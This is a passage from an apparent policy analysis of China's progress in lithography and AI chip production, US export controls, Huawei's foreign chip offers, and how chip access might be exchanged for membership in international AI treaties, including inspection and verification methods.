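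The advantages seem greatest in research, while the disadvantages matter most in the long stage between a working prototype and a dependable product. ASML's experience suggests that this stage takes most of the time, since its EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A date in the 2020s for either milestone is therefore hard to believe. This is also a reason for caution about the prediction by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that China will have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. ASML's chief executive estimated in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which is closer to the forecast.

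In 2015 China set a target of producing immersion DUV machines domestically before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, but it missed that date. In 2019 CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. With three years to go, that still looks right. But American officials were unprepared for what Chinese factories could do with imported machines. By 2022 SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made without any EUV machine.

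### The first domestic immersion machines

On 27 July 2026, a month after the forecast appeared, news broke that China had begun small-scale production of its own immersion machines. ASML lost about $44 billion in market value. Reuters named the maker the next day as Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company that hopes to take over servicing ASML's machines. It had absorbed engineering teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML delivers in a typical year.

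SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong were due to receive Aishengna's first machines for testing. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supplier delays are limiting output. Neither Aishengna nor its customers had published the machine's speed or its overlay (how precisely it lines up one exposure with the next). ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres.

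These machines fit the forecast quite well. AI Futures Project expected China's 2027 model to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. ASML took six years to get from the 1950i to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips three years after that. If China's 2026 machines are already as good as the 1950i, then at the same pace China would match the 1980Di in 2032 and start selling 7 nm chips made with its own machines in 2035. Both dates are one year earlier than the product-level dates in the table.

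Production volume is also a problem. China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need four and a half years to match one year of those imports, even if its machines were as fast as ASML's.

William Beavington of the investment bank Jefferies said earlier claims of Chinese breakthroughs in immersion lithography had proved inaccurate. He expects China to keep buying from ASML for as long as it can because ASML's machines are much better. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said it is very hard to make such a complicated machine run commercially all day, every day, for a year. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон може неволно да помогне на Китай да изгради собствена индустрия*, which reports both men's comments, also cites Bank of America data showing that chip-equipment imports into Anhui province, where CXMT is based, reached $226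 million in March, more than double the monthly average of late 2025. Lithography machines made up 57% of those imports.

The forecast should move earlier if SMIC installs many of these machines and uses them to make chips it sells. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 would also be a good sign for China, but weaker evidence, because a state-owned company can deliver machines that its customers hardly use.

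### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Engineers had finished building it early that year, using parts from old ASML machines and the second-hand market. The government runs the project, Huawei coordinates it, and more than 3,000 researchers reportedly take part. The machine produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer when Tom's Hardware reviewed the evidence in August 2026.

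Producing EUV light is only the first step toward commercial chipmaking. A weak source has to shine on each wafer for longer, so the machine processes fewer of them. One Chinese group's source has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. If exposure time were all that mattered, a wafer would take about six times as long. A second group converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light and needs roughly 5.5% for commercial use. Commercial production also requires mirrors that stay accurate, a machine that rarely breaks down, and a high share of working chips, none of which has been demonstrated with the prototype.

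Beijing wants working chips from its EUV machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are compatible with a forecast of commercial production in the late 2030s. ASML built its first full prototype in 2010, and TSMC began commercial 5 nm production ten years later. If China's first working chips mark the same stage as ASML's prototype, the same ten-year gap would put commercial production in 2038 or 2040. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China's progress two to four years behind the level that AI Futures Project assumed. If China reached ASML's 2004 stage in 2025, taking the same 16 years that passed between 2004 and 2020 would put commercial production in 2041.

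China may also have a complete ASML machine to copy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one had reached the country. ASML denied this, and no evidence for the suspicion has become public. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that having a machine would help engineers understand individual parts but would not teach them how to make the parts work together. ASML learned that through years of trial and error with suppliers it knew well, and much of that knowledge isn't visible in the finished machine.

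Xizhi, a Chinese machine that can reportedly draw lines 8 nanometres wide, is precise enough for research but far too slow for mass production. It draws with a beam of electrons, a bit like a pen, whereas ASML's lithography machines project a whole section of the pattern at once. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* examines how Chinese media presented Xizhi as a way around ASML.

### What multipatterning costs

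Until it has EUV, China has to make its best chips by multipatterning with immersion machines. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen print the finest layers, which an immersion machine must expose two to four times each, adding 12 to 36 exposures per wafer. The report estimates that Chinese factories spend one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does with the help of EUV.

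Some forms of multipatterning replace the extra exposures with extra deposition and etching. The factory prints one set of lines, coats their sides, and uses the coating as the pattern for twice as many lines. This saves time on the lithography machine but needs more of the other tools. China's progress in etching and deposition therefore makes up for part of its weakness in lithography.

The extra steps lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and large chips suffer most. A simple formula shows why:

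yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and e is about 2.718. At a hypothetical defect rate of 0.15, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of 86%, while an accelerator chip of 6 square centimetres made in the same factory would have a yield of 41%.

Coarser manufacturing also makes chips larger, because the same number of transistors takes up more room. Suppose a design needs 4 square centimetres on a foreign process and 6 on a Chinese one. Even with the same defect rate, fewer of the larger chips would fit on each wafer and a smaller share of them would work, which would cut the number of working chips per wafer by about half. Accelerators contain many identical cores, so a manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones and still sell the chip, but the chip will be slower.

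Published yields for SMIC are hard to compare without knowing which chip each one is for. The insiders in the Hindustan Times gave about 40% for multipatterned chips, while Fedasiuk and Torres give a yield as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process and a cost 40–50% above TSMC's. Those last two figures are consistent only if the cost is per wafer. If TSMC's yield were 80%, SMIC would get a quarter as many working chips from a wafer that cost 45% more, so each working chip would cost almost six times as much.

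SMIC has sold products from this newer process, including Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which was the most advanced Chinese-made chip when it appeared in late 2025. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites SemiAnalysis's judgement that it performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. AI Futures Project believes that SMIC has yet to reach a viable yield at 5 nm. The processor could be on sale despite poor yields, because Huawei may accept losses on a phone processor that would be ruinous on a chip several times larger.

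### Can existing machines make enough AI chips?

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator contains two large dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Fedasiuk and Torres claim that China's existing machines will almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026.

The report's argument starts with the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024. A machine that exposed 275 wafers an hour nonstop would make 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 of them would make about 216 million. If each wafer needed 100 exposures on these machines, they could process just over 2 million wafers a year. The report says "several million", which is possible because older machines can handle many of the easier steps, leaving fewer for the immersion machines. Real factories would produce fewer wafers because they stop for maintenance.

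Meeting Huawei's target would take only a small part of that capacity. A standard wafer has room for about 90 dies of 6 square centimetres. At a 40% yield, 36 of them would work, so 1.6 million dies would require about 45,000 wafers. Even a 20% yield would require only 90,000. AEI's claim about the machines therefore holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions.

Huawei may still be unable to make that many accelerators. In 2025, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found dies made by TSMC inside Ascend 910C accelerators, so Huawei's sales may be a poor measure of what SMIC can manufacture. Fedasiuk and Torres accept this, attributing most of the 800,000 accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 to TSMC wafers stockpiled before US sanctions. The 2026 target is therefore the first big test of Chinese production. Lithography capacity probably won't decide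 whether Huawei meets it, because Huawei also needs enough memory and packaging, and SMIC needs the other chipmaking tools and an acceptable yield.

### How many machines China has

In *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage*, published on 26 September 2026, Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS) tried to count every immersion machine that Chinese-owned factories have imported. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* gives their total as about 343 from 2012 to the first quarter of 2026. Around 270 are NXT:1980i machines, which can make 7 nm chips; 28 are more advanced and 45 are older.

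This total counts imported machines, excluding those at foreign-owned factories in China, and does not subtract machines that their owners have since retired or sold abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but warns that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts. It also lists the 28 advanced machines as 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i, while Lianhe Zaobao lists them as the 2050i and 2100i. All of these models can make 7 nm chips, so the disagreement hardly affects estimates of China's capacity.

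The CTS figures imply that China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) and AEI also give 70% for 2024. All three may rest on the same company data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate counts would be. AI Futures Project gives a lower total of about 180 DUV machines, but it covers only 2021 to 2024, so it doesn't contradict the CTS count.

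Many of the 343 machines now make memory or older chips. CTS warns that their owners could use them to make accelerators by upgrading a production line or moving a machine to another factory. They could also send half-finished wafers between factories, with each factory doing the steps it can handle. The report estimates that a single NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalents a year in an otherwise fully equipped factory. Since each 910C contains two dies, Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would require about eight machines on that estimate.

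### Computing power now and in 2035

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, but published ratios vary widely. Zakaria's estimates in H100-equivalents give a ratio of at least 30 to 1. CSIS counts 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, or about 3 to 1.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the two sources count. An H100-equivalent measures performance, so a weak chip counts as a fraction of one, while CSIS counts every accelerator once. Zakaria's Chinese figure also covers only Chinese-designed chips, not the Nvidia chips China has imported. His ratio is better for judging what China could do with its own technology. Neither fully measures the computing power Chinese companies can use, since they also rent it abroad.

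Fedasiuk and Torres estimate China's current production capacity at 1–2% of the US-led industry's. CTS modelled how this might change by 2035, and Brown explains the model in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. The model assumes that China replaces foreign etching and deposition tools, leaving lithography as the only limit, then calculates how many chips the available lithography machines could produce.

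If imports of chipmaking machines stop now, China stays far behind. Brown says that its present machines could make only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if it used them all for AI. The summary of the report in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* puts China's output at roughly a hundredth of the US total by the mid-2030s. Both figures could be right, because Brown's is the physical maximum, and output would fall to a hundredth if China used only about a tenth of its lithography capacity for AI.

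Brown thinks China could approach or even match American output within ten years if it keeps importing about 90 machines a year, growth in American production slows, and China prioritizes AI chips over other products. He calls this outcome possible but does not predict it.

The model's results depend heavily on how fast American production grows by 2035, which nobody knows. CTS also wants a complete ban on immersion sales, so its choice of scenarios deserves some scrutiny. The model assumes that China won't make enough good immersion machines until some time in the 2030s. AI Futures Project's earliest date for that is 2032, and if that is right, the ceiling would start to rise before the end of the period the model covers. But if China fails to replace other foreign tools, it won't reach even the tenth.

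A tenth of American output could still be a lot of chips. If nearly 300 machines each supported the production of 100,000 accelerators a year, China could make almost 30 million annually. This is an upper limit, because memory production would need some of those machines and many of the chips might fail. But China could stay far behind the United States and still have enough chips to make an offer of access less tempting.

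Importing lithography machines is therefore a quicker route to Chinese production at scale than making them domestically, but imports may already be slowing. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures exaggerate any fall in the number of immersion machines China buys, because the total includes ASML's sales of other equipment to other countries. Lianhe Zaobao reports that China took 60–70% of ASML's immersion shipments in the first quarter of 2026, when its share of all system sales was 19%.

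## When China could supply chips to other countries

The coalition loses its leverage over a haven state when that state can buy chips elsewhere that are good enough for its plans. China is the most likely seller, but it would need chips to spare, and the chips would have to perform well and run the buyer's software. The buyer would also have to trust China to keep delivering.

China will probably become self-sufficient in chips before it can supply other countries, though it might send a few thousand to a friendly government while its own companies were still short. A state that hoped to attract the world's AI developers would need far more. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, have arranged to buy well over a million American chips over several years.

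### How many chips China has to spare

Whether China has an exportable surplus depends on two quantities:

exportable surplus = output − domestic demand

In mid-2025 a senior American official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while Chinese demand exceeded a million. Both figures come from a Bloomberg story, Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*. They imply a surplus of

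200,000 − 1,000,000 = −800,000

which is a shortage of at least 800,000 chips.

The estimate leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers. It also leaves out 2.9 million dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC, enough for at most 1.45 million accelerators with two dies each. That stockpile probably raised Huawei's shipments in 2025, but Huawei can use it only once.

Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would give it about 800,000 of its 910C accelerators. If Chinese demand had stayed at a million accelerators, other Chinese companies would have to make 200,000 before any were left for export. Demand has almost certainly grown. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's most powerful accelerators, equal to a fifth of the 800,000, in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Prime, a Russian news agency. These estimates are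 rough because they count weak and strong chips equally and assume Huawei meets its target.

Domestic demand also depends on what Chinese companies can get abroad. The investment bank Natixis cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power overseas in 2026 (The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). If it lost all of that, its computing power at home would have to grow by about 30% to compensate. The US export rule of November 2026 targets this rented computing. It also requires chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung to get a licence before they make chips designed in China (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*), so more Chinese designers will have to use Chinese factories. Both measures should keep Chinese chips at home for longer. A deal that gave China more Nvidia chips would have the opposite effect, because it would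 free some of Huawei's chips for sale to haven states.

Today's shortage is a poor guide to when China will have a surplus, because output and demand are both growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China makes 800,000 accelerators in 2026 and wants 1.5 million, and that output doubles every year. If demand grows by 50% a year, China is still slightly short in 2028 but has 1.3 million to spare in 2029. If demand grows by 80% a year, output doesn't catch up until 2032. Predicting a precise date for the surplus therefore requires knowing Chinese demand several years ahead. The coalition might also get little warning, since in the first case a small shortage turns into a large surplus within a year.

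### What Huawei has offered abroad

Huawei has looked for foreign customers since at least 2025. The table gives each offer and its status when Bloomberg last reported on it, in July 2025 or September 2026.

| Potential buyer | Offer | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Older 910B chips, in the low thousands | Potential buyers had shown no interest |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | The same | Talks described as advanced, but no final deal |
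| Thailand, 2025 | The same | Unclear |
| Malaysia, private project, 2025 | About 3,000 Ascend chips | Huawei said it had shipped none to Malaysia |
| Malaysia, government project, 2026 | 910C chips, number unclear | Government leaning towards Huawei |
| Egypt, government data centre, 2026 | Number not reported | US officials preparing a rival bid |

Hindustan Times' *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab* stated in July 2025 that Huawei had begun selling Ascend chips in the Middle East and South-East Asia. But a more specific Bloomberg account from the same month cited people who knew of the talks and said no deal was final. Small private sales may have gone unreported. But as late as September 2026, a purchase by Malaysia's government would have been the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia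 eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*.

Huawei's offer to foreign customers has improved. In 2025 it sold the 910C only to Chinese customers and offered foreign ones remote access to a system in China built from those chips. A year later it was willing to sell the 910C to Malaysia, while its newer Ascend 950 was still in limited production. Huawei may have had more chips to spare, or it may have wanted Malaysia's business enough to make an exception.

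The Malaysian project would cost 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) and handle sensitive government data. According to 최's *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim is uneasy about the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Malaysia has reportedly chosen the state telecoms company, Telekom Malaysia, which already works closely with Huawei, to run the project. The government was also considering another way of tendering that would let Nvidia and other American firms bid more directly. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, noted that the government had not announced a supplier, and no decision had become public by 4 December.

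Buyers of the 910C also take a legal risk, because the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the chip anywhere could violate US export rules. That risk makes the chip less attractive and preserves some of the coalition's leverage, as long as buyers believe the US would act on the warning.

### Whether the chips are good enough

In 2025, both American officials and Huawei said the company's Ascend chips were at least a generation behind Nvidia's, and the gap was still wide in September 2026. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, according to an AFP report in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

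How much the gap matters depends on what the haven state wants to do. Running a finished model is much less demanding than training a new one. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *The Other AI Race* that DeepSeek's models can run on Ascend chips, and that these chips are good enough for many routine tasks. They expect China to compete in many markets before it can make large numbers of top-quality chips. The coalition could therefore lose its leverage over a state that only wants AI for schools and government offices years before it loses leverage over one that wants to host the training of leading models. The second kind of state is the greater threat to an agreement on powerful models.

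Software is a further obstacle, because developers who built their systems around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, must adapt their code to run on Ascend. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, however, treats this as a smaller obstacle and argues that Chinese developers can move to different hardware within months. That may well be true of a large Chinese laboratory with few other options, but a haven state has to attract foreign companies that can go elsewhere, and many of them will not want to rewrite their code.

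China can offset some of these weaknesses with low prices and loans. Lu and Winter-Levy cite estimates that Chinese digital products cost up to 30–40% less than foreign rivals', and Chinese state banks lend for data centres without demanding political reforms. This could win over a government with a tight budget, though probably not a Gulf state that can afford the best chips.

Deliveries of American chips have also become less dependable. After the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Sources in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, did not know whether the halt was temporary. A government that expects such interruptions will value access to American chips less, so the coalition can lose leverage even if Chinese chips don't improve.

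### Getting by without Chinese chips

A haven state could also use chips it already has, smuggle more, rent computing power or make do with less demanding models.

Stockpiling can happen quickly while the rules allow it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop overseas branches of Chinese companies from buying the best American chips without a licence. By then those branches may have bought hundreds of thousands in a year, according to one industry source in Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The new guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips or suppliers to stop servicing them. A state planning to stay out of a treaty could buy heavily before announcing its decision.

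Smuggling has supplied individual laboratories, but supplying a whole data-centre industry this way would be much harder. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) traces a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a legal shipment to Malaysia. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that sold it, had obtained the export permits and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. In October 2026 a Chinese reseller advertised 80 servers with 640 chips to Russian buyers (TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*), although investigators could not confirm that it had ever shipped restricted chips. An eight-chip server like these cost about $1 million on China's grey market in April. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $12.5 billion. A state could also hardly hide data centres that it advertised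 to foreign companies.

Enforcement varies by country. Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, but its government admits it has no specific law against re-exporting them. Thailand has not fully implemented its export-control system and Indonesia has no dedicated one, according to an analysis in The Diplomat reported by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

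Chinese companies have shown that renting can work on a large scale. Natixis estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or as much as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The United States can restrict renting too. Under the November rule, overseas data centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies need a US licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one (CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*). The rule still has gaps. For example, Chinese companies can lease data centres in the United States itself, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

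Renting chips located abroad is less useful to a haven state than to a Chinese AI company. The haven could use AI, but the chips would be under another country's laws, so it would have nothing to offer developers who wanted to avoid a treaty's rules unless it rented from another haven or from China.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the need for the best chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that they offer some of the most advanced capabilities at a fraction of the cost and that no supplier can revoke access to them. But countries can't be sure that new ones will keep appearing. Alibaba already offers its most advanced models only through paid access, according to Ko's *Jensen Huang scandal shakes Southeast Asia’s data centers*. Open-weight models weaken the coalition's hold over countries that want to use AI, but they do little to help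 a country that wants to host the training of more powerful models.

### Whether buyers are turning to China

Many countries keep ties with both American and Chinese suppliers so that neither can dictate to them. In November 2026 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that wider US controls could make Asian economies diversify faster and create openings for Chinese chipmakers. It cited a 13 November Reuters story, Kok and Latiff's *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom*, which reported that the region's chip and data-centre industries expected closer American scrutiny.

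The Reuters story doesn't support the newspaper's conclusion. Executives worried about delays and a possible shock to the Malaysian market. But one analyst said operators would still get Nvidia chips if they could prove where each chip was and who it served. Another did not expect tighter rules to hurt Singapore's or Malaysia's chances of buying them. Nobody quoted in the story mentioned switching to Chinese chips.

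The United States announced its rule three days later. Chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. Malaysia probably has the most to lose in the region. Its second finance minister said, "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). In the worst case, CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects the rule to cut the country's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Defying Washington could cost more, because the United States invested about 60 billion ringgit in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 38 billion from China (The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*).

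Investors may respond in ways that don't help China. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* expect the exemption to favour American cloud companies. One thought cloud providers might buy from more chip suppliers, but did not say these would be Chinese. The Singaporean bank DBS thinks investment could move to places with fewer regulatory hurdles (The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*). Ko sees an opening for South Korea, and Japan has already issued a joint declaration on sovereign AI with the Association of South-East Asian Nations.

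The Chinese argument still has some merit. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said in Beijing in June 2025 that restrictions encourage others to look for alternatives. The Elcano Royal Institute expects countries outside Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on chip supply chains, to eventually buy Chinese hardware. Malaysia, one of those countries, was already leaning towards Huawei two months before the new rule because it wanted control over its data, and the rule gives it another reason. An adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* lists sovereign AI projects among those hit hardest, because the countries behind them want to own their chips and cannot simply rent from an American cloud company.

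Malaysia seems to want Huawei chips for its most sensitive data and American chips for its commercial data centres. That would weaken the coalition's leverage without ending it, since Malaysia would still lose a great deal if it lost access to American chips. By 4 December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, so it was too soon to tell whether it would change what other countries buy. Malaysia's choice of supplier will be early evidence of whether a government will accept weaker chips and American displeasure for the sake of independence. Even if Huawei wins the contract, a haven for training leading models would need many more chips than Huawei is known to have offered anyone abroad.

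## How chip access could be exchanged for treaty membership

For now the coalition still has something to trade. How much it has left to offer afterwards depends on what it hands over.

### Three ways to spend leverage

"Spending" leverage can mean lifting an existing restriction, promising members a continued supply, or threatening to refuse non-members.

Lifting a restriction, especially one on tools, uses up leverage. Suppose the Netherlands let ASML sell China ten more NXT:1980i machines in return for China ratifying a treaty. By the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate, those ten could support the production of about a million accelerators a year that China might otherwise have had to import. The coalition could refuse to sell more machines or service those ten, but it couldn't take them back.

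By promising continued supply, the coalition keeps its leverage after each delivery. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile, because developers have to keep buying new generations to stay competitive. A country that receives chips this year will want next year's as well, and it has less reason to buy worse ones elsewhere. Chinese chips may still improve and weaken the coalition's position, with or without the promise. The promise also means that the coalition can no longer withhold the same chips to win a trade dispute.

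Threatening to withhold chips has little downside for the coalition as long as the other government gives in. If it doesn't, the coalition must either lose credibility or carry out the threat, and a country cut off from chips starts looking for other suppliers.

The United States can also use its leverage for purposes unrelated to AI agreements. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth over $1 trillion. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the measure also eased exports of technology for oil and gas production. These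 are ordinary reasons to favour an ally, and none includes a promise about how the UAE will govern AI.

Arrangements that supply chips without requiring treaty membership make a later bargain harder. If a country can get the same chips without joining, the coalition has no leverage over it. The coalition would have to end these arrangements, or let them expire, before it could offer chips in return for membership.

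### Three treaty designs

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would both let companies keep developing more powerful AI under safety rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone, wants development to stop, possibly for decades. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

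| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members receive | AI hardware and a share of AI's benefits, such as cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash | The right to import the best AI chips in large numbers | AI chips, with approval presumed; chipmaking tools only if the governing council agrees unanimously |
| Members accept | National safety rules that meet common standards; inspections and reviews by other members | National rules that satisfy a new international agency; chip tracking | No training run above 10²⁴ operations; chips in declared and inspected sites; limits on AI research |
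| Non-members are denied | AI chips, and perhaps large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Large numbers of the best chips | AI chips and tools, with refusal presumed; other advanced chips unless authorised |
| China | Membership left open | Probably outside at first, with a route to chips if others can verify its compliance | Joint leader with the United States, each with a veto |
| A state that breaks the rules or leaves | Risks expulsion and the loss of AI hardware and software | Cannot import the best chips until it complies again | Must give up its large chip clusters on leaving; may face sanctions or, as a last resort, military force |

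The Secure Chips Agreement is the least demanding proposal. It covers only the chips used in leading AI data centres, which Belfield estimates are about one in 400,000 of all chips, and it would build on existing export controls. Governments would first set up a chip registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then audit the chain of owners and add security features to the chips, and only then make imports depend on membership.

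The MIRI draft would restrict members so heavily that access to chips alone is unlikely to persuade states to join. Its limit of 10²⁴ operations is below what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so members would mostly use their chips to run existing models. For a state that wanted to host the training of leading models, the burden C would be very high and the chips would be less valuable, which lowers A. Scher and colleagues expect governments to join mainly because they come to understand the danger. Access to AI infrastructure would be a further encouragement, and states that refused would face sanctions.

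The designs also differ in what happens when China has chips to export. If China is outside the agreement, as Belfield thinks more likely, it can sell to any haven that refuses to join. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and was not a member. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because China would also have to refuse to sell to non-members, so a Chinese surplus would increase the agreement's leverage over havens.

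It is less clear what the coalition could offer China to join. Belfield's route to the best chips was more attractive in 2024 than it is now, because Washington allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case without requiring treaty membership. The MIRI draft would give China chips quite freely but let the United States veto any sale of lithography machines to it. If Anyone Builds It, a website with a near-identical draft, explains that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a state could join, use the machines to build its own supply chain and then withdraw. That is a good reason for caution, but the veto would let the United States withhold what China probably wants most from the coalition.

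All three designs face the objection that they would create a permanent hierarchy. Belfield accepts that critics could call his agreement unfair and arrogant, and thinks large importers without strong AI rules, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could resent limits on their access. The MIRI draft goes furthest towards such a hierarchy, because it would let the United States and China amend the treaty without a vote by any other member. But its training limits also bind those two countries, and its council can admit more states. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive benefits to help shape the whole package from the start.

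These measures give other countries more influence over the rules, but not over the supply of chips. Under the MIRI draft, a member could comply for twenty years and still have no right to buy a lithography machine. The coalition can hardly grant such a right, because its leverage depends on other countries not making their own chips. It can only make the unequal arrangement more tolerable, for example by accepting the same inspections in its own data centres.

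### An exchange with a host state

A hypothetical state makes no chips, hosts data centres for foreign AI companies and wants 400,000 new accelerators over the next four years. The treaty resembles O'Keefe's or Belfield's, so its members can train powerful models if they follow common safety rules.

#### The offer

The coalition offers a schedule of deliveries and asks for ratification and inspections in return. The simplest offer is an exemption from an existing licence requirement. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that needed American licences for advanced chips before November 2026, and the November rule added five more. Membership could give these countries licence-free access to advanced chips without the coalition first imposing a new ban.

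An offer can also name the companies it covers and set an end date, as the American arrangement with the UAE does. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that G42 and Core42, the UAE's two main AI computing companies, lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then. An expiry date lets the coalition reconsider the offer without having to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

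#### Legal commitments

The state ratifies the treaty and passes a law that lets a regulator enter data centres, demand records and stop a training run. The law has to bind foreign tenants, because they might come to avoid the rules. Belfield suggests that developers notify the regulator before a large training run and submit a risk assessment, and that independent testers examine the finished model. The coalition ships no chips until the law is in force.

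#### Inspection

Inspectors begin by counting the chips the state already has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that this could start immediately if inspectors had physical access to data centres, where they would also install cameras to make sure no chips left the building. A newer method would have each chip reply to servers around the world, so that the delay showed roughly where it was. This would be less intrusive, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

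Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could record every chip's work to show that the hours unaccounted for were too few to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would repeat some of the recorded jobs to check the record, but they would need a computing site that both sides trusted with the data. Another method divides the chips into small groups, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The groups could still run finished language models efficiently, but would be poor at training a large new one together. Scher and Thiergart think this method needs only minor changes to existing technology, although most of the methods they review would take years to develop.

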